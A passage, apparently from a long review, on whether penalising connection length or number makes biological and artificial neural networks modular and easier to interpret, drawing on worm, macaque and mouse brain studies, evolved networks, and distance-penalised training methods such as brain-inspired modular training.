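The worm's modules also disappear, or nearly so, when a program minimizes only wiring cost. About 60% of the worm's neurons are in its head, where connections are very short, so the program puts nearly all the connections there and links the rest of the body in a thin chain, with just enough connections to keep it attached. When the program also favours short paths, it adds long links from hubs in the head. Those links now hold the body neurons in the network, so other connections can go to neighbours in the tail and the nerve cord, and these form modules. Minimizing wiring cost therefore produces clear modules in the worm only in combination with another pressure, whereas in the macaque it is enough by itself, because the cortical areas already lie in two spatial clusters.

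At the best settings of α, the model put about 77% of the worm's neurons in the right module, far more than chance would. For the macaque, with α near 0.9, it often predicted that the hub would be V5/MT, an area that handles visual motion and is the best-connected area in the real network. At lower values of α, it usually predicted the primary auditory area, which has only two connections in the real data.

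The model did less well on individual connections. It recovered about 60% of the macaque's wiring pattern and just over 30% of the worm's, compared with 19% for random networks in which each neuron keeps its real number of connections. The real networks contain far more long connections than the model predicts. Chen and colleagues therefore agree with Pan and colleagues that the worm uses much more wire than wiring cost and path length can explain. They disagree mainly about how much credit to give a model that reproduces most of the groups but misses most of the worm's connections.

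One reason to think wiring economy explains less is that Chen and colleagues gave their program the real positions. The program connected clusters of neurons that were already close together, so its modules largely repeat the layout. In the macaque model, all but one of the 103 areas belonged to the module that matched their spatial cluster. But if Raj and Chen are right that the layout follows from the connections, the positions already contain much of the information about those connections. Explaining the modules would require explaining why the neurons were clustered in the first place.

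### Whether the worm's modules do separate jobs

Biologists have traced several of the worm's behaviours to specific neurons by killing neurons one at a time, often with a laser, and watching what the animal could no longer do. Pan and colleagues compared seven of the resulting circuits, including those for egg laying, feeding and sensing touch, with their six modules and found no one-to-one match. The modules also mixed sensory and motor neurons, although motor neurons dominated one of them.

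The wiring still partly reflected function. The circuits for feeding and for exploration share no neurons, but their neurons are spread over the modules in similar proportions, and the two behaviours are closely related in the living worm. The wiring was also a good guide to which neurons are important. Pan and colleagues picked out 23 neurons that had many connections inside their own module and a substantial share outside it. Of these, 20 belonged to known circuits, including all the command neurons that switch the worm between crawling forwards and backwards. In one shuffled network, 49 neurons qualified as hubs of this type or an even more widely connected one, and fewer than half of them belonged to known circuits. The wiring was a good guide partly because the command neurons have so many connections, since most of them stood out in the shuffled network too.

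Pan and colleagues suggest that modules and circuits do not match in the worm because it has too few neurons for them to specialise, so one neuron has to serve several behaviours. On this view, mammalian brains should be easier to interpret, and at a coarse scale they are. Modules in the wiring of cat and macaque cortex correspond broadly to the visual, auditory and other systems, which shows roughly what a region deals with. But tracing a decision from visual input to movement also requires knowing which regions take part and what each contributes.

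### One decision across the whole mouse brain

Until recently, laboratories studied different regions during different tasks, usually regions they already expected to be involved. The International Brain Laboratory instead had 12 laboratories train mice on the same task and record from points on a grid across one side of the brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 139 mice. The laboratories inserted Neuropixels probes, thin needles that record many neurons at once, 699 times. The probes passed through 279 brain areas and recorded 75,708 clearly separated neurons. The main analyses used 62,857 of these neurons, in 201 regions.

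In each trial, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to bring it to the centre by turning a wheel with its front paws. The mouse got a drop of water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a wrong one. The patch was sometimes faint or missing, but for stretches of about 50 trials one side was four times as likely to be correct as the other, so a mouse could do better than chance by remembering recent trials. The mice chose correctly 81% of the time.

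Meshulam and colleagues used several methods to look for signs of the task in each region's activity. One method, decoding, trains a statistical model to predict a feature of the trial, such as the side of the patch, from the activity of a group of neurons. Decoding is sensitive, but its results are easy to misread. A mouse that sees the patch on the left usually turns the wheel accordingly, so the model can predict the patch's side even from neurons that reflect only the choice. A stricter test examined one neuron at a time and compared trials that differed in only one respect.

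Responses to the patch were the least widespread. By the stricter test, only 0.5% of neurons responded in the first tenth of a second to the side it appeared on. Even in the visual cortex the figure was at most about 10%, perhaps because many neurons there respond to other parts of the visual field. The timing fits the textbook visual pathway. The signal appeared after about 34 milliseconds in the visual part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, after 42 in the primary visual cortex, and after 57 and 78 in two further visual areas. But at 100 to 120 milliseconds it also appeared in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain that few people would include in the visual system.

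Signals related to the mouse's choice were more widespread. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, 4% of neurons fired differently depending on whether the coming turn was left or right. Many of the strongest signals were in the hindbrain, midbrain and cerebellum, although much of the earlier research on decisions had concentrated on the cortex. The speed of the wheel could be read from activity in 163 of the 201 regions, and whether the mouse had just been rewarded could be read from nearly all of them. Much of the reward signal probably reflects licking, because activity in many areas rose and fell together about ten times a second during rewards, in time with the tongue.

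Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems serves a given behaviour. The recordings show where information is more clearly than they show what uses it. A region may carry information about a choice because it helps make the choice, because it prepares the body for the movement, or because the whole brain changes state when the animal moves. The study could not determine whether the different systems contribute differently, and in earlier experiments, silencing regions with decision-related activity sometimes had little effect on behaviour.

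Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to audit a brain region by region. The third of the four checks requires a part to have few, known inputs and outputs, and here signals about movement and reward reached nearly every part. Distance did not seem to confine these signals much either. Wiring falls off steeply with distance, but the strength with which activity in one region predicted later activity in another was only weakly related to the distance between them. The regions came from a standard anatomical atlas, so the study does not show what modules identified from the wiring would look like. But it gives little reason to expect that different borders would confine signals this widespread.

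### Lesions, and a chip with known parts

The strongest evidence for specialised brain regions comes from brain damage. Zihl, von Cramon and Mai (1983), in *Selective disturbance of movement vision after bilateral brain damage*, described a woman who could no longer see movement after a stroke-like injury to both sides of the brain, though she still saw colours and recognized objects. The injury included the human counterpart of V5/MT. Neurologists find such cases more convincing when another patient has the opposite pattern, keeping the ability the first patient lost and losing one the first patient kept, because then the lost ability cannot simply be the harder one. Widespread signals in mice are compatible with this evidence, since many regions may receive information about movement while only a few are indispensable for seeing it. The macaque's V5/MT is both its best-connected area and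 one of the most specialised, so dense outside connections need not prevent a region from specialising.

Selective damage can still mislead researchers about what a part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulation of a fully documented chip, the processor from an early Atari games console. They treated three games as the chip's behaviours and disabled its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games, which in a brain would look like evidence of a specialised part. But the chip has no parts for particular games. Its transistors make up general components, such as circuits that add numbers, and a game fails when it depends on the broken transistor. Recordings of individual transistors and statistical summaries of the whole chip's activity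 also showed patterns without revealing how the chip was organised.

The comparison is a little unfair to neuroscience. A processor is built to run any program, so nobody should expect it to contain a region for each game, whereas evolution had hundreds of millions of years to build machinery for seeing movement. A single transistor is also a much smaller target than a region of cortex. But the experiment shows a weakness in the check on removal, because whether a part seems to have one job depends on which behaviours the experimenter tests. The chip was modular and its designers could name every component, yet someone who did not already know what computations to look for could not identify those components by removing parts.

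### Where wiring did predict activity

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built an artificial network with the measured connections among 64 types of cell in the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects motion. The connection map lacked some values they needed, such as how quickly each cell responds, so they set those values by training the network to detect motion in video. They used no recordings of the fly's neurons in the training, yet the simulated cells behaved much like the real ones, in agreement with measurements from 26 earlier studies. This is close to the fourth check, prediction on cases that did not suggest the explanation.

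Lappalainen and colleagues had several advantages over the studies of the worm's modules and the mouse's regions. They had the connections of individual cell types, whereas most mammalian maps show only the links between regions containing millions of neurons. The fly's visual system also repeats the same small circuit across the field of view, so a few values, shared by all cells of a type, describe a large network. Most importantly, they had a good idea of what the circuit was for. Pan and colleagues also had a complete wiring map, but they analysed it without specifying a task. From the map alone, they could infer which neurons were likely to matter but not what those neurons did.

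Sparse wiring, not modularity, helped the fly prediction. Lappalainen and colleagues found that their method is more likely to recover the right activity when each neuron has few connections, because fewer mechanisms can then fit the same wiring and do the same job. If that holds more widely, penalizing connections could make a network easier to understand by removing most of them, even if the rest don't form modules.

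## Simulated evolution with a cost on connections

Clune and colleagues tested whether a cost on connections makes networks modular by simulating the evolution of populations of small networks. The networks do not learn, so their connections change only by random mutation from one generation to the next. Better networks leave more copies.

### The retina task

Each network takes input from an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns count as objects, with slightly different ones on each side, and the network has to determine whether both sides contain an object. An engineer would probably build a detector for each side and combine their outputs. The scoring doesn't require this design, since it measures only the share of the 256 possible patterns that the network classifies correctly.

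Each network has eight inputs, one output and at most 14 hidden neurons between them, in layers of up to eight, four and two. Connections run only from one layer to the next, and each has a weight of −2, −1, 1 or 2. In every generation, a network has a 20% chance of gaining a connection and a 20% chance of losing one, and its weights may also change slightly.

Some populations evolved under selection for performance alone, and others under selection for both performance and a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The inputs and the output have fixed positions, with the pixels in a row one unit apart. Before calculating the cost, the program places the hidden neurons where they make the total smallest. Because the lengths are squared, the best position for a hidden neuron is the average position of the neurons it connects to. A neuron connected only to two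 adjacent pixels sits halfway between them and has a connection cost of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If it is connected only to the pixels at opposite ends of the row, the cost is 3.5² + 3.5² = 24.5.

Clune and colleagues used an algorithm that treats performance and connection cost as separate measures, preferring a network that is at least as good as another on both and better on one. Keeping the measures separate meant they didn't have to decide how much connection cost was worth one wrong answer. To make performance matter more, they counted cost only 25% of the time, at random, but the results were similar when they always counted it. Each condition had 50 trials, with 1,000 networks evolving for 25,000 generations.

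| Measure | Performance alone | Performance and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (median) | 98% | 100% |
| Q (median) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials in which left and right inputs fell in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials in which one neuron gave the full answer for the left side and another for the right | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" (median) | 65 | 3 |
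| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" (median) | 222.5 | 12 |

The last two rows come from a further experiment, in which Clune and colleagues took networks that already answered one question correctly and let their descendants evolve to answer the other. The second question requires the same two detectors but combines them differently. The networks evolved with a connection cost adapted about 20 times as fast. Their modular structure is the obvious explanation, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the cost, which still applied after the switch, or from that of having fewer connections to get right.

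Two controls show that the cost itself mattered. In the first, selection still had two objectives, but a random number for each network replaced the connection cost, and both performance and Q were lower. In the second, mutations deleted connections ten times as often as they added them. This did not produce modules or even reduce the number of connections, presumably because networks that lost useful connections left fewer descendants.

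### Why the cheapest networks are modular

To find out why the cost had this effect, Clune and colleagues mapped the best possible performance at each combination of cost and modularity. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible networks, too many to check, and a random sample of more than two billion contained no good ones. They therefore wrote a search program that favours networks that perform well and differ in cost or modularity from those already found.

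Networks that performed perfectly varied widely in both modularity and connection cost. Selection for performance alone therefore does not favor a modular network over a non-modular one that gives the same answers. But below a cost of about 125, perfect networks with lower costs tended to be more modular, and those with the lowest costs were highly modular. Adding a cost on connections moves a population towards these low-cost, highly modular networks.

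This also helps explain why an extra constraint improved performance. Many populations evolved without the cost stayed in a region of non-modular networks with high connection costs, which did not contain the best solutions. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) uses the same task and describes it as deceptive, meaning that small improvements can lead a search away from the best solution. The advantage may not be general. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), a connection cost again made networks more modular and helped them solve a problem sooner, but networks evolved without the cost eventually performed about as well.

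Part of the relation between connection cost and modularity does not depend on the task. Clune and colleagues also found it in randomly generated networks, regardless of performance, which is expected because sparse random networks have high Q. The cost-selected networks had fewer connections than the others, so sparsity alone may explain some of the difference between 0.42 and 0.18. The neurons that compute the answer for one side are better evidence of organisation, because removing connections at random would be unlikely to produce them.

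### Length, number and tasks without parts

Geometry could have caused the separation of left from right, because the left pixels are next to one another and a cost on length favours connections between neighbours. Clune and colleagues tested this by shuffling the positions of the inputs at the start of each trial. The median Q was still 0.35, well above 0.18 and not significantly different from the result with the pixels in order. They also tried a cost based only on the number of connections, which also raised both performance and modularity.

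This is encouraging for anyone who wants to make artificial networks modular, because a penalty on the number of connections does not require a layout. But the experiment gives little support to the idea that distance in particular causes modules, since having few connections was enough to produce them on this task.

The connection cost also raised Q on a task with no separable parts, though not as far as on the original task. The networks had to answer whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina. A penalty can therefore produce networks that score as more modular even when there are no separate jobs for the modules to do, and someone who saw only the wiring might wrongly infer that the network contained two detectors.

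Even on the original task, 44% of the cost-selected networks did not separate the left inputs from the right. The cost produced a clean division more reliably when the task itself divided more cleanly. One such task consisted of five independent problems. Each had two inputs and one output, which had to be on when exactly one of the inputs was on. Nearly every cost-selected network had a separate module for each problem, and almost none of the other networks did. Ordinary tasks, such as continuing a text, do not have a predefined set of independent sub-problems.

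Clune and colleagues write that functional modularity makes evolved networks easier to understand, and this is hard to dispute for the best examples. One can find the two halves from the wiring, and in some networks each half passes on its complete answer through a single neuron. But they did not test understanding, for instance by switching off one half and checking that only that half's job failed. The task also makes it impossible to test predictions on new inputs, because the networks evolved on all 256 possible inputs.

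Another group evolved the communication network on a computer chip and also found that giving cost more weight led to more modular designs, according to the review *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022).

### Goals that change

Before 2013, the leading explanation for why modules evolve was changing goals. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in 2005 that modules appear when the environment keeps presenting new problems made of the same sub-problems. In the retina task, the goal would alternate between "both sides" and "either side". A network with a separate detector for each side has to change only the part that combines the detectors' outputs, while a network without separate detectors may have to change much more. In their simulations, alternating goals produced modular networks and a fixed goal did not. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular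 Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later analyzed the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically, including how changing goals can speed up evolution.

Some evidence for this comes from nature. Clune and colleagues cite a finding that bacteria have more modular metabolic networks if their environments change more often. But nobody knows how many natural environments change in the required way, with the sub-problems staying the same. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* points out that the effect also depends on the rate of change and does not appear in every type of network.

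Clune and colleagues compared the two explanations directly. A connection cost with a fixed goal produced about as much modularity as goals that changed at the most effective rate, and more than goals that changed slowly. Combining a connection cost with changing goals produced more modularity than either alone. The researchers suggest that a connection cost could start the evolution of modularity. Natural selection cannot favour modules for speeding up adaptation until a network is modular enough to adapt faster, but a connection cost can make a network that modular before it gains this benefit.

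Besides connection costs and changing goals, specialization may also drive modularity. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) studied gene networks that must produce a new pattern of activity in some conditions while keeping an old one in others, as different tissues of one body do. Modules help because changes for one pattern do not disrupt the other. A later study, *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, found that selection for a second pattern raises modularity more in sparser networks. This combined effect resembles Chen and colleagues' model, in which the worm's modules appeared only when the program favoured both short wires and short paths.

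### Short connections and learning

The idea that short wiring produces modules is older than these experiments, and the first tests of it used learning instead of evolution. In *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, Jacobs and Jordan (1992) trained networks with a bias toward short connections. The networks tended to split tasks into subtasks, and their units came to respond to small regions of the input, as many neurons in the brain do.

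Clune and colleagues write that the generality of this result came into question when it was not replicated with other learning algorithms. For this they cite *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* (Bullinaria, 2001), which concerns a different argument for modules, that two tasks interfere when they share neurons. The paper does not test a preference for short connections.

Bullinaria evolved networks to identify which of nine shapes appeared on a 5 × 5 retina, and in which of nine places. Evolution determined how many of the 18 hidden neurons connected to the "what" outputs, the "where" outputs or both, and each network then learned its weights. When the networks learned by minimizing squared error, evolution separated the two tasks almost completely. With cross-entropy, another standard error measure, nearly all the hidden neurons came to serve both tasks, and the networks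 learned better.

The explanation lies in how fast each method corrects mistakes. If an output neuron should give t but gives o, the changes to its incoming weights are proportional to

squared error: (t − o) × o(1 − o)

cross-entropy: t − o

If an output o is 0.99 and should be 0, the correction is about 100 times as large under cross-entropy as under squared error, because squared error multiplies the correction by o(1 − o), which is about 0.01 here. When two tasks share neurons, training on one sometimes pushes the other's output to such a wrong value. With squared error, the network recovers slowly, which makes separate neurons an advantage, but with cross-entropy it recovers quickly and can benefit from sharing. Language models normally train with cross-entropy, so this kind of interference gives little reason to expect modules in them.

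Bullinaria's *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems* (2007) returned to the same task and limited the number of connections, regardless of their length. Without the limit, the best networks shared their neurons, whether they had 9 hidden neurons or 1,000. As the allowed fraction of possible connections fell towards a half, the number of shared neurons fell almost linearly, and below a half there were hardly any.

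The figure of a half follows from the design, which has nine "what" outputs and nine "where" outputs. A hidden neuron that serves both tasks has 18 outgoing connections and one that serves a single task has nine, so giving every neuron one task uses exactly half the possible connections. The networks could also have met the limit by losing connections at random and continuing to share neurons between tasks, but those that used separate neurons for each task learned faster. Modules were therefore a good way to use scarce connections, even though they were a disadvantage when connections were plentiful.

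Bullinaria also describes a simulation, made with Bowers, in which networks grew from stem cells. Modules formed only when connections were limited in length and the outputs for the two tasks were far enough apart. This agrees with Jacobs and Jordan. But Bullinaria warns that such limits make the result hard to interpret, because the modules may be an efficient design or merely the best one the limits allow.

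Reducing the number of connections may not produce modules if the search cannot choose which ones to remove. Dehghani (2026), in *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, evolved networks to predict a chaotic system. Evolution could adjust only five general settings, such as network size and the number of connections per neuron, and a program then wired each network at random. Over the generations, the average connection cost fell from about 68 to 29, while the average Q stayed within about 0.002 of zero. The method used to find modules does not search for the highest Q, so these values are not comparable with those from the retina task, but they provide no evidence that lowering the connection cost made the networks more modular.

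Modern training adjusts every weight separately, so it can be selective in a way that Dehghani's procedure could not. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) trained small networks on five arithmetic rules at once. With a penalty that drives weights to zero, a small set of weights could be extracted for each rule that kept most of the accuracy on that rule but less on the others. A penalty that mainly shrinks weights without removing them gave larger sets and weaker specialisation.

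## Networks trained with a penalty on distance

Simulated evolution can use any measure of wiring cost, because it only has to compare finished networks. Most artificial networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss and then adjusts all the weights together. Gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of connections, because that number stays the same until a weight reaches exactly zero. Researchers who want to reduce wiring during training therefore penalize the size of each weight, scaled by the length of its connection.

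The experimenter first gives every neuron a position, for example on a line, on a square grid or in a box, and calculates the distance between each pair of neurons that could be connected. Training then minimizes the task loss plus λ times the sum, over all connections, of length times absolute weight.

This penalty pulls each weight towards zero with a force of λ times the connection's length, however small the weight already is. A weight settles where that pull balances the benefit to the task, so a connection four times as long keeps a nonzero weight only if strengthening it reduces errors four times as fast. Many connections don't meet that threshold, and their weights end up at or near zero. If every connection had the same length, the penalty would be L1 regularization, a standard way to make networks sparse. Networks trained with L1 are therefore the natural control for testing what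 distance adds.

### Why position matters

In an ordinary network, the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes neither the network's outputs nor its L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. A layer of 100 neurons therefore has about 10¹⁵⁸ equivalent orders.

A distance penalty favours some orderings of the neurons in a layer over others. Suppose inputs A and B are one unit apart, with a hidden neuron 0.1 units directly above each. The neuron above A reads only B, with a weight of 2, and the neuron above B reads only A, with a weight of 3. If the penalty is each weight times the horizontal plus vertical distance it spans, the total is 1.1 × 2 + 1.1 × 3 = 5.5. Swapping the hidden neurons while keeping their connections reduces the penalty to 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5 without changing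 the function the network computes.

*Seeing is Believing* conjectures that artificial networks are less modular than brains because of this freedom to reorder neurons, but that can only be part of the explanation. Exchanging two neurons leaves the same units connected to one another, so it can affect Q only by changing which connections the penalty removes later. In Clune and colleagues' evolved networks, a cost on the number of connections also produced modules, even though that cost ignores position.

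### Brain-inspired modular training

The method in *Seeing is Believing*, called brain-inspired modular training, also swaps neurons during training. Gradient descent is bad at moving a neuron's function to a better position, because it would have to weaken a useful connection before its replacement became useful. So every 200 training steps, the method ranks the neurons in each layer by importance, measured as the total size of their weights. It then swaps each of the top 6 or 30, depending on the experiment, with the neuron in the same layer that saves the most wire. In most experiments, it can also reorder the inputs and the outputs.

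The first tests used formulas with a known structure. In one, the network had to compute two outputs from four inputs. The first output depended only on x₂ and x₄, and the second only on x₁ and x₃. The trained network split into two unconnected parts, one for each output. In another, three outputs were sums of the squares of the inputs, and one layer of the trained network had exactly three active neurons, one for each square. A third formula was the distance between two points, √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). One layer of that network had a single active neuron, whose activity closely followed the quantity under the square root.

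These networks are so sparse that one can write down what they compute. For example, one of them squares a number with a single hidden neuron:

x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84 σ(1.53x), where σ(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

For x = 1 the formula gives 0.98 instead of 1, and for x = 0.5 it gives 0.30 instead of 0.25. The training inputs ran from −1 to 1. For an input of 2, the formula gives about 2.7 instead of 4, so a reader can predict that the network will fail there, and roughly by how much. The fourth check requires this kind of prediction, and few other networks trained with a distance penalty come as close to passing it.

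The loss of accuracy was modest on most tasks. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. On the three formulas, the error rose by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11, though it stayed small.

Modular addition is a harder case because the structure of a good solution is less obvious. The network learned to add two numbers perfectly on a clock face with 59 hours, and its diagram looked like three separate trees. In two of the trees the 59 numbers were arranged in a circle, and in the third they formed a bow tie. The circles lined up with individual neurons, whereas earlier researchers had found such circles in ordinary networks only after mathematically processing the neurons' activity.

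Removing any one of the three trees reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. *Seeing is Believing* compares the trees to majority voting for error correction, but a majority vote of three can usually survive the loss of one voter, and this network could not. It seems more likely that each tree supplies part of the evidence and that only the sum of all three picks out the right answer. The trees are also not specialised in the sense of the second check, because they all do the same job. A diagram with three clear modules is therefore not enough to show whether they do different jobs or contribute to the same one.

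The diagrams also change with the starting weights. Adding random noise of about one millionth to those weights produced quite different wiring in the last part of the network. Other random starts gave different numbers of trees, though usually an odd number. An account of one trained network therefore may not apply to another with the same design and data.

Transformers raise further problems. *Seeing is Believing* tried the method on a transformer with two layers and a residual stream of 32 numbers per token, which had to infer a multiplier w from one example and apply it to a new input. Every layer reads from the same stream, so the stream's positions need a single order that suits all the layers. Attention heads (units within an attention layer that work in parallel) restrict the exchanges further, since neurons can move only within their own head. The experiment also left out layer normalization,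 a standard component that rescales the stream, because it works against sparsity. The penalty covers only trainable weights, so it doesn't apply to passing information along the stream.

The resulting diagram made it easy to see which neurons were active, but not where the network encoded the known variable w, even though the transformer was small and the diagram was sparse and local. No single neuron determined w, and pairs of neurons encoded it nonlinearly.

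### A sheet of neurons that learns many tasks

*Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) applied the same training to a recurrent network, whose neurons feed back into one another so that it can remember earlier inputs. The network had 400 neurons on a 20 × 20 grid and was trained on 20 tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks share components, such as remembering a direction, so a good network might use one group of neurons for each component.

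About 100 neurons in the middle of the grid did nearly all the computation. Liu and colleagues grouped them by how strongly each neuron's activity varied in each task. Neurons in the same group tended to be neighbours, and a coloured map of the groups looked rather like a map of brain areas. Most strong connections were short, but their lengths had a second, smaller peak at about 0.6 on a grid one unit wide, which may come from connections between groups.

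Liu and colleagues tested the clustering by shuffling the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times. For the original and shuffled layouts, they measured how spread out each functional group was and how many neurons had no neighbour from their own group. The network trained with the distance penalty had clearly tighter groups than its shuffled versions. Networks trained with L1 regularization or no penalty looked the same as their shuffled versions.

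This comparison is less informative than it looks. An L1 penalty doesn't depend on neurons' positions, so the network's functional groups will be scattered over the grid however well separated they are in the wiring. A fairer control would also move connected neurons together in the L1 network. *Seeing is Believing* did this for one small formula problem, exchanging neurons during training without the distance penalty. It found the resulting diagram reasonably interpretable, though less so than when it used both the exchanges and the penalty. The recurrent experiment shows that the method arranges neurons by function on the grid, but not whether the network's wiring is more clearly divided into groups than an L1 network's.

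The first 20 tasks also require little wiring inside a group, because a network can solve them with connections from each neuron to itself. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the neurons in a line and 84 harder tasks that need neurons to work together, and again found spatial clusters. The distance penalty gave a better trade-off between errors and sparsity than L1 regularization on the grid, but the two were about equal in the line. They did not remove any of the groups to see which tasks failed.

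### Spatially embedded recurrent networks

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, had a different purpose. They wanted to know whether a few physical constraints could explain several features of primate brains at once. Their networks have neurons at fixed places in a three-dimensional box, and the penalty on each connection is the product of three things:

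penalty = γ · Σ (|weight| × distance × communicability)

Here γ plays the same role as λ above. Communicability measures how easily a signal can spread from one neuron to another by any route. To calculate it, one scales the weights by each neuron's total connection strength, giving a matrix M, and then takes the matrix exponential:

C = 1 + M + M²/2 + M³/6 + …

M contains the direct connections, M² the two-step routes, M³ the three-step routes, and so on, with longer routes counting for less. The penalty is therefore greatest for a strong connection between two distant neurons that are also linked by many other routes.

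The networks learned a simple task. A goal appears in one of four places for 20 time steps and then vanishes. After a 10-step delay, the network is given two possible moves and has to choose the one that leads closer to the goal. Achterberg and colleagues found that the networks became modular and small-world, meaning they had dense local clusters but short paths overall. Neurons with similar functions were near one another. The neurons also had mixed selectivity, meaning that a single neuron responds to a combination of things, such as the goal's location and the available moves.

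Finding all these features together supports the theory that simple constraints shape brains, but it is less encouraging for interpretability. The networks that developed modules also developed mixed selectivity, which is close to what researchers on language models call polysemanticity. A network can be neatly divided in space even though one-word labels do not fit its individual neurons.

Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, tested the effects of distance and communicability separately and in combination. They trained networks of 100 neurons with four penalties: weight alone (L1), weight times distance, weight times communicability, and the product of all three. For each penalty, they trained 1,000 ordinary networks on the goal task, gradually increasing γ. They also trained 100 spiking networks, whose neurons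 communicate in brief pulses as real ones do, to recognize spoken digits.

Modularity (Q) rose during training in both the L1 networks and those with the full penalty, but it rose further with the full penalty. The two groups differed more in entropy, which measures how evenly the weights are spread over the possible connections. With the full penalty, more modular networks had lower entropy, meaning that a small set of connections held most of the weight, whereas modular L1 networks had high entropy. The distance term seems to be the main reason, since networks with only the distance penalty had the lowest entropy.

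Sheeran and colleagues describe the resulting connectivity as readily interpretable given the constraints, which is true in a narrow sense. If training penalizes long connections, an observer can predict that shorter ones will be stronger. In an example network they were, with a correlation between length and relative weight of −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end. But this prediction about where the strong weights are doesn't explain how the network remembers the goal.

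The penalty also changed how the networks computed. The distance between two neurons is the same in both directions, and the weights in the two directions became more alike. In a recurrent network with perfectly symmetrical weights, patterns of activity grow or fade but, to a first approximation, do not rotate or oscillate. The spatial networks moved towards this condition as the penalty increased, while the L1 networks did not.

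Béna and Goodman observed that modules appeared in both lines of work only when another technique was added to the connection cost. Brain-inspired modular training also exchanged neurons, and the spatially embedded networks also used communicability. A later comparison by Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, supports their caution. They built eleven versions of a recurrent network, some with neurons at positions measured in a mouse's visual cortex, and trained each version 20 times on three tasks. The most modular versions, with a Q of 0.4 to 0.5, combined the measured positions with the original communicability term. Versions with a different communicability term had low entropy and performed well, but were much less modular.

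Shakiba and colleagues also found that initial weights based on the activity of real neurons improved performance more than the positions did. They helped just as much when the researchers shuffled which neuron got which weights.

Placing a network's units at real brain positions can help it predict brain activity. Sevenster (2025), in *Cortically Embedded RNNs*, placed units at the centres of macaque and human cortical areas and penalized distance along the cortical surface. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* reports that networks with realistic geometry predicted brain scans that had not been used to build them, and that this depended on the regions being in their true places. This result is about predicting brain activity, whereas an auditor of an artificial network needs to predict the network's own behaviour.

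### How strong the penalty should be

Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, compared networks trained with and without a wiring cost while keeping the number of connections fixed. This comparison is one of the most useful because sparsity cannot explain a difference in modularity (Q) between the two groups. Their main networks had 131 recurrent neurons at random points on a circle, with fewer than 10% of the possible connections. During training, a program repeatedly deleted connections and added the same number elsewhere. In the networks with a wiring cost, the loss included connection length times weight, and new connections were more likely to be short.

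The wiring cost improved accuracy in four types of recurrent network and on three datasets: handwritten digits, hand gestures and human activities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the geometry narrows the search for good weights, and that the search may be more efficient because neurons can't be freely reordered.

They then varied the penalty's strength from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² in networks that recognized activities such as walking and sitting. As the penalty rose, accuracy at first improved or held steady, and Q increased considerably. Q peaked near the range where accuracy was best, and both declined under stronger penalties. The same pattern appeared with three methods of replacing connections, each run ten times.

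A developer may not have to choose between modularity and performance, at least in small networks, and a higher penalty on distance does not always make a network more modular. Modularity and performance peak together, but this does not show that modules caused the good performance. As with the brain maps, a preference for short connections can raise Q by itself, so a random network with the same distribution of connection lengths is still needed as a control.

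Zhang and colleagues did test what the modules do. In one network with a wiring cost, an algorithm that searches for a high Q found four modules. Removing any one of three of them almost abolished the network's ability to recognize several activities, including walking. The results for falling are unclear, because the paper lists it among the activities the network recognized less well after these removals, but then says removing two of the modules did not harm recognition of falling.

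Zhang and colleagues measured how unevenly the damage from removing a module was spread across the activities, and how unevenly each activity depended on the different modules. Both measures were higher in networks with a wiring cost, for all three methods of replacing connections. They conclude that the modules are relevant to the tasks and help with interpretation.

The evidence for specialisation is weaker than this suggests. If removing any one of three modules stops walking, no single module is responsible for walking. Module size may also have affected the measures, because the networks without a wiring cost divided into more modules. Each of these contained fewer neurons on average, so removing one would tend to do less damage of any kind. It is hard to know how much of the uneven damage comes from specialisation without a control like that of Hod and colleagues, who used random groups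 of the same size.

The method did reproduce one feature of real nervous systems, the distribution of connection lengths. Zhang and colleagues placed artificial neurons at the positions of 279 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and, in another experiment, 177 neurons in a sea squirt larva. At intermediate penalties, the distribution came close to the animal's while accuracy remained stable. Weaker or stronger penalties gave a worse match. This fits the earlier evidence that the worm uses little wiring, but well above the minimum possible.

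### Agents with a module for each direction

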